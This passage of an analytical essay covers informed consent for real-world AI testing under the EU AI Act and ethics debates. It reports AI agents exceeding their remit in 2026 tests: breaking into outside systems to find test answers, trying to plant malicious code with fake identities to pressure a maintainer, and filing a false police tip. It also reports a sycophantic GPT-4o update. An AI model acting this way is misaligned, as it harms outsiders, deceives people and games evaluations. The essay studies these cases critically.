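Article 61, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, sets out what consent involves. Subjects must agree freely and in advance, after learning what the test is for, how long they will take part and how to have the system's decisions reversed. The company must keep a dated record of their consent and give them a copy. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and ask the company to delete their personal data, but withdrawing does not affect what was done before.

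These requirements closely resemble the medical ones, except that the Belmont Report requires researchers to explain the risks, while Article 61 mentions only the "possible inconvenience" of taking part. A regulator could reasonably treat the risks as part of the "nature" of the test, which companies must also explain. Otherwise a company could describe the risk that its chatbot will miss a heart attack as an inconvenience.

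According to a separate introductory passage in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, consent to a test is distinct from consent to the use of personal data. A company testing a high-risk system in the EU therefore could not rely, as Facebook did, on users' acceptance of a data policy.

The only exception to consent is for law enforcement, and only where asking would make the test impossible. For example, police who want to try software that assesses the reliability of evidence might not be able to warn the suspects. In that case neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the subjects, and the police must delete the subjects' data afterwards. These strict conditions may be hard to enforce, because people who do not know they are in a test cannot withdraw or complain.

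### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended these rules in July 2026. Article 60 had covered only the sensitive uses in Annex III. It now also covers AI in lifts, toys, medical devices and other products covered by the first part of Annex I, the Act's list of product safety laws.

A new Article 60a covers the second part of that list, which includes cars, aircraft, ships and trains. EU countries may allow companies to test high-risk AI in these products on the public, but do not have to. A country that does so must adopt a framework for the tests and notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, before using it. The company must agree a plan with the authority responsible for that kind of product, and a lack of reply does not count as agreement. Subjects must still consent and can still withdraw, and the six-month limit still applies.

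However, Article 60a leaves out the condition that people can reverse and disregard the system's outputs. Lawmakers probably had little choice, since nobody can reverse a self-driving car's braking once it has caused a collision. The Act therefore requires reversibility for software that ranks job applicants but not for software that steers a lorry. Subjects who agree to a test of lorry-steering software depend more on the test plan and the people supervising it.

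Under Article 76, authorities can suspend a test, end it or order changes if there is a serious incident or the company breaks the conditions. The 2026 amendment gives the authorities that oversee cars, aircraft and similar products the same powers over tests under Article 60a. Article 76 also lets authorities relax some conditions in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a company develops a system under official supervision. They may drop the six-month limit and the special protection for vulnerable subjects, but not the consent requirement.

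The testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The main safety duties for high-risk systems on sale will apply later. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay is meant to leave time for technical standards.

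The delay also postpones the article that classifies systems as high-risk, but the consent rule probably still applies from August 2026. A company could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, so the rule has nothing to apply to. But Article 60 refers directly to the lists in the annexes, and lawmakers are unlikely to have brought it into force in August 2026 intending it to have no effect for 16 months.

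### Consent before the sale but not after

The AI Act's duty to obtain consent ends when a system goes on sale. A jobseeker can refuse to take part in a trial of software that ranks applications, but once an employer has bought the software, the Act gives her no right to stop its use on her. Article 60 also does not cover A/B tests of products already on sale, even if the company assigns people at random and studies what happens to them.

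| | Real-world test before sale | Use after sale |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Required, with an exception for law enforcement | Not required |
| Leaving | At any time, without giving a reason | No general right to refuse under the Act |
| Check beforehand | An authority approves the plan | The provider shows that the system meets the safety requirements, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Time limit | Six months, plus six more if necessary | None |
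| Reversing outputs | Required, except under Article 60a | A human overseer must be able to override the system, from the same dates |
| Serious incidents | The provider must report them | The provider must report them |
| Liability for damage | Yes | Yes |

The argument for this difference is that product safety law and liability protect users in place of consent once a product is on sale. Test subjects use a system that nobody has yet shown to be safe, so being able to refuse is one of their few protections. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider will have to assess and reduce the risks, check the quality of the data, and show that the system is accurate and that people can oversee it. If the provider does this properly, later users face less uncertainty than the test subjects did, just as patients who take an approved drug know more about it than trial participants did.

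After the sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. If authorities find that the system breaks the rules, they can order the provider to fix it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A patient deciding whether to trust the health chatbot has no comparable way to investigate it.

Liability gives companies a further reason to be careful. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was negligent. The directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts are still deciding how far it covers AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother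 to bring product liability claims against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over her son's suicide.

Requiring consent after the sale would also be impractical for some systems. If job applicants could refuse to be ranked by software, employers would have to run two selection procedures and find a way to compare the results. Borrowers with poor records could refuse to be scored. The EU instead relies partly on disclosure. Organisations that use Annex III systems to make decisions about people will have to tell them so. EU data protection law also gives people a right not to be subject to major decisions made entirely by machine, though with important exceptions.

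One weakness in this argument is that liability and incident reports also apply during tests, yet lawmakers did not think they made consent unnecessary there. The reason for treating released systems differently must therefore be the checks they pass before going on sale. For most systems in Annex III, the provider carries out those checks itself. A company with a stake in the result decides whether its own product is ready, which is the conflict of interest that independent review exists to control.

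Those checks are not yet compulsory either. Until December 2027, a company can sell new recruitment software in the EU without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, but it needs applicants' consent to test the same software before selling it. The Act also exempts systems already on sale by then, unless their makers change the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. For now, this gives companies an incentive to release early and test little. The incentive should weaken once the requirements apply, because companies will need evidence to meet them.

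Liability also does not cover some of the harms that high-risk systems are most likely to cause. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It does not compensate someone merely because she lost a job or was refused a loan as a result of faulty software. She might sue under discrimination law, but she would first have to find out what the software had done. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make claims about AI easier to prove, then withdrew it in 2025.

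The comparison with medicine is also incomplete, because a doctor needs a patient's consent to treat her with a drug even after regulators have found it reasonably safe and effective. The AI Act adopted medicine's consent rule for research but not its rule for treatment. That makes sense if consent exists only to prevent harm, but safety checks cannot replace consent if it also exists because people have a right to make certain decisions for themselves.

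For many products this matters little, because the buyer has already decided to use them. Someone who downloads the health chatbot has chosen to use it, even if she knows less about it than she should. But the jobseeker did not choose the software, since the employer bought it and agreed to its terms, and she may have to accept its use to apply for the job.

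## Identifying who bears the risk, including people who never use the system

A jobseeker never uses the software that ranks her application, but a mistake in it can keep her from getting the job. A rule requiring companies to get their users' consent would not help her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the basic case of consent as one in which a person agrees to something that someone else will do to them. That agreement does not cover anyone else, so the employer cannot consent for the jobseeker, and the owner of an experimental self-driving car cannot consent for pedestrians.

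Most of the risk in a drug trial falls on the people who signed up for it. The risks of AI systems often fall on a wider group, so anyone applying the medical consent rule to AI must first work out whose consent to seek.

### What asking would mean for different people

Suppose a hospital adopts the health company's chatbot. The company can easily ask patients for consent on the screen before they type in their symptoms. But a patient may also describe her mother's dementia or her brother's drinking, and she can't consent for them. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, warned that consent provides only a limited justification for actions, and perhaps even less as information technology stores and handles more personal data.

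The hospital might also let the software decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. Those decisions would affect people who may never use the software. The hospital knows who they are and could ask most of them for consent, but it would need a second procedure for anyone who refused, as an employer would for job applicants.

Bystanders are people exposed to a system's risks who have not chosen to use it. If a chatbot wrongly tells a user that her new medicine won't make her drowsy, she may fall asleep at the wheel and hit a cyclist. The company could not have asked for the cyclist's consent beforehand, since nobody knew she would hit him.

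Some risks fall on everyone. If the chatbot recommended antibiotics too readily to millions of people, resistant bacteria would become more common, and anyone might later catch an infection that drugs no longer cure. To get consent for that risk, the company would have to ask everyone alive, including small children, and it still could not ask people born later.

### Hansson's case against asking groups

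Martin and Schinzinger wanted engineers to seek the public's informed consent, and other writers made similar proposals for land-use planning and business. Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that these proposals fail wherever a decision affects people as a group. Doctors deal with patients individually, so one patient can accept a treatment that another refuses. In *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice* (2006), Asveld also names scale as one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology, because medical practice typically involves a single patient. A city that allows driverless cars onto its roads cannot allow them for some pedestrians and forbid them for others.

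Hansson thinks nobody can say precisely enough whose consent a company should seek, because there is no sharp boundary between the people a project affects and everyone else. He also objects that informed consent gives each person a veto. In a drug trial the veto does little harm, because researchers leave out anyone who refuses. But if a town of 50,000 needed every resident's consent to a chemical plant, one resident could stop it for the other 49,999, perhaps hoping the company would pay her to change her mind.

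His main objection is that consent invites people to accept or reject a finished proposal, whereas he wants the public to take part in the whole decision, including the search for alternatives. When the hospital asks residents about the chatbot, they can say yes or no but have no chance to suggest hiring two more nurses instead.

The veto is a serious problem, but the objection about finished proposals shows only that a community needs more than consent. A town that had helped design a project would presumably still want to be able to turn it down. Subjects in medical trials rarely help design them, but researchers still need their consent.

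Hansson also limits his conclusion to a company's dealings with groups. He allows that informed consent may suit its dealings with individuals, such as customers and employees. His argument therefore doesn't excuse Chai Research for not asking the users of its companion chatbots for consent, though it does count against requiring the health company to ask every cyclist in town.

### People whom researchers cannot identify

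In his doctoral dissertation, *Prototype Ethics*, Mollen (2025) develops Hansson's point about whom to ask into what he calls the identification problem. Many rules of research ethics assume that researchers know who their subjects are, but in tests outside the laboratory they often don't.

People sometimes disagree about who bears the risk. Biologists planning field trials of gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population, want to involve the local community but cannot agree on who belongs to it. In other cases, the group at risk is clear, but nobody can identify its members in advance. Mollen's main example is a death in Arizona.

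Uber had been testing self-driving cars on public roads in several American cities. In March 2018 one of them hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a four-lane road near Tempe. The car's software failed to identify her as something it might hit, and a smartphone distracted the person monitoring the car. Uber's standards for test drivers were lower than those of other self-driving car companies. Neither Uber nor the state of Arizona had told the public about the experiment.

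Uber could not have asked for Herzberg's consent, because it had no way of knowing that she would cross the road in front of its car. But even without knowing who she was, it could have told people in Tempe that the cars were there and run a safer test.

Mollen argues that the identification problem affects much more than consent. Researchers who do not know whom they have exposed cannot debrief those people, let them withdraw, compensate them for injuries, or give the most vulnerable extra protection. He cites France's nuclear tests in the Algerian Sahara around 1960, which spread fallout over neighbouring countries. By the time France accepted responsibility and offered compensation in 2010, many of the victims had died or were hard to trace. Nomads had also collected contaminated scrap from the test sites and made it into jewellery and kitchen utensils, which spread the contamination far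 beyond the desert.

He adds that researchers cannot weigh a test's risks against its benefits without knowing exactly who bears them. This seems too strong, since Uber could tell without identifying individuals that pedestrians would bear much of the danger and get little of the benefit. Knowing what kinds of people are at risk is often enough to make a test safer and to decide whom to consult.

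The people at risk are also harder to identify in some settings than in others. Facebook knew exactly whose News Feeds it was changing. Amazon tested a robot called Digit in its American warehouses, where it could easily have listed the staff working nearby. The Dutch police gave a hundred officers body cameras and sent them out among the public, so they could not list everyone the cameras would affect. Like Facebook, an AI company can identify its users, but like the police, it cannot identify bystanders. Mollen thinks it is worse for researchers to be able to identify people and not do so than to be unable to.

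The American political scientists Rose McDermott and Peter Hatemi do not accept difficulty as an excuse for failing to get consent. "If one can manipulate millions, then one can consent millions," they write in a passage that Mollen quotes. Governments already use radio, billboards and phone alerts to warn the public about fires and road closures, and researchers could announce experiments the same way. This is a good answer to Uber, which announced nothing. But an alert informs residents without giving them a way to refuse the test, except by staying away from it.

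### When refusing means staying away

Mollen calls this *coupling*. Two options become coupled when a person can no longer choose or reject one without the other. His example is Stratumseind, a street of bars in the Dutch city of Eindhoven, where a two-year test used coloured lighting to try to reduce aggression. Once the test began, people could no longer have a drink there without taking part in it. Anyone who does not want to help a supermarket test software that looks for shoplifters must shop elsewhere, and nobody could avoid a test that altered the world's climate.

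One objection is that coupled options are common. A toll road couples driving with paying, and few people think it wrongs drivers. Mollen replies that drivers know about the toll, and that a road built as a toll road doesn't take away a free route they used to have. He accepts that turning a free road into a toll road might raise the same questions as a test does.

Coupling alone therefore does not make a test wrong. Mollen suggests that it matters more when people would have to give up something important to avoid the test, when the test is dangerous, and when they have no say in it. Most people would give up very little by avoiding one supermarket, but they would have to give up most of their ordinary lives to avoid the roads.

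If all the large employers in the jobseeker's field use the same ranking software, she cannot look for work without accepting it. Users of the health app can usually get advice somewhere else, but a patient at the town's only emergency department can't. Companies can sometimes let people refuse a test and keep using the service, as Facebook could have done by leaving the ordinary feed in place for anyone who declined. They can rarely offer bystanders a similar choice.

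Coupling also weakens the argument that people accept the risks of new technology by taking part in modern life. Herzberg's use of a public road is no evidence that she accepted Uber's test. Nobody had told her about it, and she could have avoided it only by staying off the roads.

### Approval by a group

Residents' agreement may still matter even if no resident can have a veto over a decision that affects a whole town. Towns, trade unions and countries regularly make decisions that bind all their members, by voting or through representatives. In collective approval, a body entitled to decide for a group gives permission in place of each member's consent. If a company needs this approval, someone outside the company must learn about the risk and may refuse it. A council can also ask for changes or propose alternatives, which answers Hansson's complaint about finished proposals.

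In medical research, someone else decides for a patient who cannot. This is only a partial precedent for a council deciding for its residents, because the person deciding for a patient has to act in that patient's interest, while a council weighs some residents' interests against others'.

The Uber case shows how weak some forms of collective approval are. Arizona's elected government arguably accepted the risk for everyone in the state when it let the company test its cars with little oversight. But publicity is at least as important to collective approval as disclosure is to individual consent, because residents who have not heard of a decision cannot object to it or vote out the officials who made it.

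McDermott and Hatemi argue that even perfect individual consent would not protect societies. Their 2020 essay, summarised in Lab Manager's *Researchers*, warns that ethics rules written decades ago leave both individuals and whole societies unprotected. In some studies of voter turnout, they say, researchers changed the outcome of elections by sending voters racially charged letters and telephoning them. The result of an election binds people who never received a letter, so the recipients' consent would not have been enough. McDermott and Hatemi therefore want respect for societies as well as Belmont's respect for persons. The same concern would apply to a company whose chatbot shifted the opinions of millions of willing users before an election.

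The proposed remedy is for universities, journals and professional associations to adopt and enforce new standards. This could restrain academics but would have little effect on an AI company that doesn't need to publish. Journals and professional associations can stop researchers from imposing a risk on the public, but they have no authority to accept one on the public's behalf.

Respect for societies can also conflict with respect for persons. Suppose 90% of a town's residents vote for a driverless car trial because it will shorten their journeys, but most of the danger falls on the 10% who walk. The consent requirement exists partly to prevent a majority from approving risks that other people will bear.

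Mollen uses Hansson's distinction between two ways of weighing risks. On the collectivist principle, a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total risks, whoever receives them. On the individual principle, the benefits to each person must outweigh the risks to that person. The town's vote might satisfy the collectivist principle, but it fails the individual one. Yet the individual principle would also block most roads, factories and power lines, because someone nearly always gets more risk than benefit.

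A reasonable compromise would let majorities accept small risks for everyone but give more say to the people who would bear serious ones. The town might have to build safer crossings before the trial, or get agreement from a group that represents pedestrians. Companies would still need individual consent where they can ask for it, so the health company would need consent from its users as well as permission from a public body for the risks to everyone else.

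### AI agents that reached people outside the test

In 2026, several organisations discovered that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had acted on outsiders during tests. These outsiders were bystanders in a stronger sense than usual, because the researchers had not meant to involve them at all.

In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents from several companies. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project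 and used fake identities to press one of its maintainers to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases the agents came close to succeeding and only human vigilance stopped them.

The same month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and of other organisations. The agents were looking for the answers to their test. Privacy International's *When AI agents act outside their remit* reports that they ran code on dozens of servers and reached a limited amount of private data. Anthropic has also reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

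More ordinary tests also put outsiders at risk. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or a login token. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. One test required Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

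| Test | People and organisations affected | Asked beforehand? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving cars, 2018 | Elaine Herzberg, who died, and other road users | No | Uber suspended its tests in Arizona |
| AISI's cybersecurity challenge, 2026 | Software maintainers, GitHub and some of its users | No | AISI told GitHub, which helped it notify the users |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, 2026 | Hugging Face, other organisations, and anyone whose private data the agents reached | No | OpenAI disclosed the incident and called it a "warning shot" |
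| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | The owners of the systems that Claude entered | No | Anthropic notified them all |
| Anthropic's web page test, 2026 | Philadelphia police and, potentially, a victim's family | No | Anthropic told the police in October |

The researchers could not have asked these people for consent, because they did not know whom the agents would approach. Herzberg could not have been asked in advance either, but these people should have been easier to protect. The makers of a self-driving car must eventually test it near pedestrians to learn how it behaves around them. AISI's challenge, however, took place on a simulated network, and AISI (2026) describes the targets as real people who were not involved in the evaluation. The evaluation did not require exposing them to the agents, so keeping the agents away from them would have been better than seeking their consent.

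AISI has since decided that staff must justify internet access for each evaluation. It acknowledges that it had considered the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. In effect, it had accepted a risk on behalf of outsiders who had no one to represent them.

Testers also cannot rely on the agents to leave outsiders alone. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated AISI's evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

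Agents leave records, so their victims are easier to trace than those of a nuclear test, though tracing them can still take months. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a case from January, which it found in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million. The Philadelphia police learned about the false tip only nearly twelve weeks after the model sent it and criticised the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

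Anthropic considers the impact of these actions minimal, and the police website had marked the model's false murder tip as spam before any detective saw it. The police replied that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". They have a point, because Anthropic is badly placed to judge how much a false tip from its own model matters to the victim's relatives.

Telling people afterwards resembles debriefing, but by then they can only ask for redress. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence. A software maintainer working alone would have little hope of winning such demands. Criminal law may not help either. Privacy International notes that Britain's computer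 misuse law punishes people who intentionally gain access they know is unauthorised, and a developer may have neither intended nor expected what its agent did.

### Can anyone consent to superintelligence?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that the consent requirement rules out building superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. He argues that building one would be an experiment on everyone alive. Experiments on people are ethical only if the subjects give informed consent, which requires them to understand what they are agreeing to. But nobody, including the builders, could explain how a superintelligence worked or predict what it would do, so he concludes that nobody could give informed consent to the experiment.

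Other critics have called AI development an experiment but asked for less. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which urged companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months while people worked on safety and regulation. The companies did not pause. If Yampolskiy is right, six months would have been enough only if researchers had learned to explain and predict the systems in that time.

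The argument depends on the word "experiment" having the same meaning throughout. Building superintelligence is an experiment in van de Poel's broad sense, because nobody has experience of it. But the rule that experiments need each subject's consent comes from medicine, where researchers choose their subjects and can leave out anyone who refuses. Van de Poel does not extend that rule to every experiment in his broad sense.

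People can also consent to effects that nobody can predict. The first people to take a new drug agree to effects that nobody fully knows, and their consent is valid if they understand how little the researchers know. People always consent to an act under some description, and "a risk of unknown size, possibly including human extinction" is a description they can understand. Someone dying of an incurable disease might have good reason to accept that risk. Yampolskiy could reply that the drug volunteers have animal studies to go on and are risking only their own lives, and this is an important difference.

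He could also argue more simply that even if some people could consent to superintelligence, others would refuse and infants could not answer, and the builders would have no way to keep them from being affected. This version is hard to dispute, but it gives every person on Earth a veto, which Hansson considers unrealistic for a chemical plant.

Critics can also object that people impose risks on one another all the time without asking. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and aircraft fly over houses whose owners never agreed. If the lack of consent were enough to make a risk wrong, driving would be wrong. Superintelligence may be different because the possible harm is so large and could be permanent, but then the risk is wrong partly because of that harm, not only because people didn't consent.

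A better test is whether the risk is fair to the people who bear it. Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving roughly qualifies, because most people both impose the risk and bear it, and nearly everyone benefits from the roads. It is less clear that superintelligence does, because a few companies would impose the risk, most people would impose nothing comparable in return, and nobody has settled how those people would share in the benefits.

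Supporters can answer that new medicines and greater wealth would help nearly everyone. If the danger were small enough, this might satisfy the collectivist principle. The individual principle would be harder to satisfy, because a patient with months to live might gain more than she risked, while a healthy child in a country with little access to the technology might not.

The republican tradition that Mollen describes offers another way to judge fairness. It holds that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives, even if that power is never used. A company that could decide alone to expose everyone to superintelligence would have such power, and its decision would wrong people even if the technology turned out to be harmless. People would need some control over the decision, including a way to stop it.

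How much control they need depends partly on how likely a disaster is. Mollen suggests that fears of superintelligence may be among the unlikely scenarios that van de Poel warned against. Anthropic's warning to investors about existential risks makes that view harder to defend than it was in 2025.

Neither account of fairness supports Yampolskiy's absolute ban. Both would allow people to build superintelligence if there were good evidence of its safety, a fair division of the benefits, and approval from a body that was free to refuse. But no existing body is entitled to give that approval, because a parliament can accept a risk only for its own citizens. American voters, for example, cannot accept one for people in Kenya.

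## Weighing the scale and reversibility of harm

Most AI products don't threaten human extinction, but so many people use them that even a rare harm can injure thousands. Unlike drug companies, however, AI developers can withdraw or repair their products within hours. Ethics committees have long weighed the risks of medical trials, but those trials begin with a few dozen people and take years to reach a few thousand.

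### How a drug trial widens

An ethics committee has to weigh a new blood thinner's risks against its benefits before anyone knows how often it causes bleeding or how bad the bleeding could be. Researchers therefore learn about these risks a little at a time.

The FDA's *Step 3* describes the usual sequence of drug trials. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and use animal results to adjust the dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and can last two years. Phase 3 includes 300 to 3,000 and lasts one to four years. The results from each group help to justify the risk to the next, larger one. About 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% of those pass Phase 2, and 25–30% of the remainder pass Phase 3. Only six or seven in every hundred pass all three, so good results in a small group are a poor guide to whether a drug will succeed.

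Researchers also need time, because many serious side effects, such as liver damage, do not appear after a single dose. For drugs meant for long-term use against conditions that are not life-threatening, the FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) generally recommends testing the drug on 1,500 people, with 300 to 600 taking it for six months and 100 for a year. Even so, the agency expects some risks to appear only after approval, when tens of thousands or even millions of patients take the drug.

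Drugs also go from a few thousand people to perhaps millions, but doctors prescribe a new drug to one patient at a time, based on evidence that took years to gather. In April 2025 OpenAI expanded a ChatGPT update from a test on a small number of users to all of them in two days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to decide to take the new version. The company had released five major updates to the same model in about a year, so most versions would have been replaced before a six-month safety study of them could finish.

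### One user in ten thousand

Suppose the health company's chatbot has 100 million users, and an update will cause a serious breakdown in 1 of every 10,000. Each user's risk is 0.01%, but 10,000 people will be harmed.

A committee might well call this minimal risk, meaning no worse than the risks of daily life, since an American's chance of dying on the roads in a year is slightly above 1 in 10,000. But if the update did all its harm in a week, the risk would be more than 40 times that of dying on the roads in the same week. The definition also doesn't depend on how many people face the risk, so a committee that applied it to a test on 100 people would have to reach the same answer for a release to 100 million.

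The company could try the update on a smaller group first. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the probability that none of *n* users is harmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, this probability must be 5%, which happens when *np* is about 3, because e^(−3) is 0.0498. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the company must watch about 30,000 users.

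This is the rule of three, which can also be used in reverse. If something has not happened to any of *n* patients, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this calculation to surgeons who report no complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and apply it to groups of more than 30.

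| Users watched | Chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-10,000 harm | Rate that could still be true if nobody is harmed | People harmed at that rate among 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 in 33 | 3 million |
| 1,500 | 14% | 1 in 500 | 200,000 |
| 3,000 | 26% | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 1 in 333,000 | 300 |

The four-week trial of 981 ChatGPT users would have had only about a 9% chance of including one such case. A popular app can easily find 30,000 subjects, which would be a huge task for a drug company, but monitoring them is harder. The app's records show whether a user came back, but not whether someone who stopped using it was in hospital or had lost interest.

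The company may also see a case without recognising its cause, because people have breakdowns without using a chatbot. Suppose 10 users in 10,000 would have had one this month anyway and the update raises this to 11. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the company would need about 1.6 million people in each of two randomly assigned groups. The FDA suggests larger trials for this reason when a drug may add to an already significant rate of illness. The company's test would cause about 160 breakdowns. That is a lot of people to injure without their consent, but far fewer than the 10,000 the company would injure by releasing the update to everyone and learning nothing.

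### Does a larger number strengthen each person's claim?

Suppose two companies release the same faulty chatbot, one to 100 users and the other to 100 million. A woman who uses either company's chatbot faces the same 1 in 10,000 risk of harm. If the larger company ought to ask for her consent first, the smaller one probably should too, since her risk is the same. Her claim to be asked seems to depend on her own risk and on how hard it would be to ask her.

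The number of users matters more when the company decides whether to release the chatbot and how much to spend on making it safer. A safeguard that costs $10 million and prevents all the harm would cost the larger company $1,000 for each injury avoided. The smaller company can expect only a hundredth of an injury, so the same safeguard would cost it $1 billion per injury avoided.

One objection is that the smaller company will probably hurt nobody, whereas the larger one will almost certainly hurt thousands. Some philosophers judge a risky act by the complaints of those who end up harmed, however small their risk was beforehand. On that view, the larger company cannot excuse itself by saying that each user's risk is very small. This makes the release harder to justify, but it doesn't give each user a stronger claim to be asked, since 10,000 of the 100 million users would have a breakdown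 even if they all agreed.

Some people can also be in much greater danger than the average risk suggests. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) spoke to mental health professionals who thought people prone to delusional thinking were among those most vulnerable to a chatbot that always agrees. Studies suggest that such people could make up 5% to 15% of the population. If all 10,000 breakdowns occurred among a vulnerable 5% of users, each of those 5 million people would face a risk of 1 in 500. That higher risk would give them a much stronger claim to a warning than other users have. A company with 100 users would have about five such people and could learn almost nothing about their risk, but one with 100 million users could estimate it.

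### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had an early sign of trouble in March 2025, when chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Engineers were then preparing the next update to GPT-4o, the model most users got by default. They made many versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. One version, later known inside the company as HH, stood out in an A/B test on a small number of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

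The engineers trained the model by having it write responses, scoring them with a set of reward signals, and adjusting it to produce more responses like those with high scores. For HH, they added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in its account of the failure, OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

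The safety tests missed the flattery. They dealt mostly with malicious users and with questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Yet OpenAI's own guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, the tendency to please users by agreeing with and flattering them, and its competitor Anthropic had had a test for it since 2022.

Accounts differ on how clearly the testers who had doubts about HH explained them. According to OpenAI, the hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI could have described the danger to users before the launch, even though the company had not measured it. In either case, OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test.

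OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised everything. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

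OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call". It promised to treat behavioural problems, such as those involving deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

Five days is fast compared with medicine, where withdrawing a drug can take years. But OpenAI acted quickly partly because the flattery was so crude that people mocked it. Users in the A/B test had liked HH, and a model that flattered more subtly might have pleased users for months.

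### What a rollback can undo

Restoring the old model did not fully solve even the technical problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, and Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. The company kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August.

A rollback also cannot undo harm the model has already done. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 to get help with schoolwork and began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. It sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family, and in its last messages it gave him instructions for a method. He died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released HH. Other users recovered, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that for some the effects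 had lasted weeks or months. Restoring an earlier version of the software cannot give users back that time, or repair a marriage or career that someone damaged while deluded.

A product becomes harder to withdraw once people depend on it, as Collingridge warned in his account of the control dilemma. OpenAI saw this with Replika, a companion app that used its technology. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote online that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings.

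The same thing happened to OpenAI in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. By October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was telling staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a goal of raising daily use by 5% before the end of the year. Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and the company let customers choose friendlier personalities.

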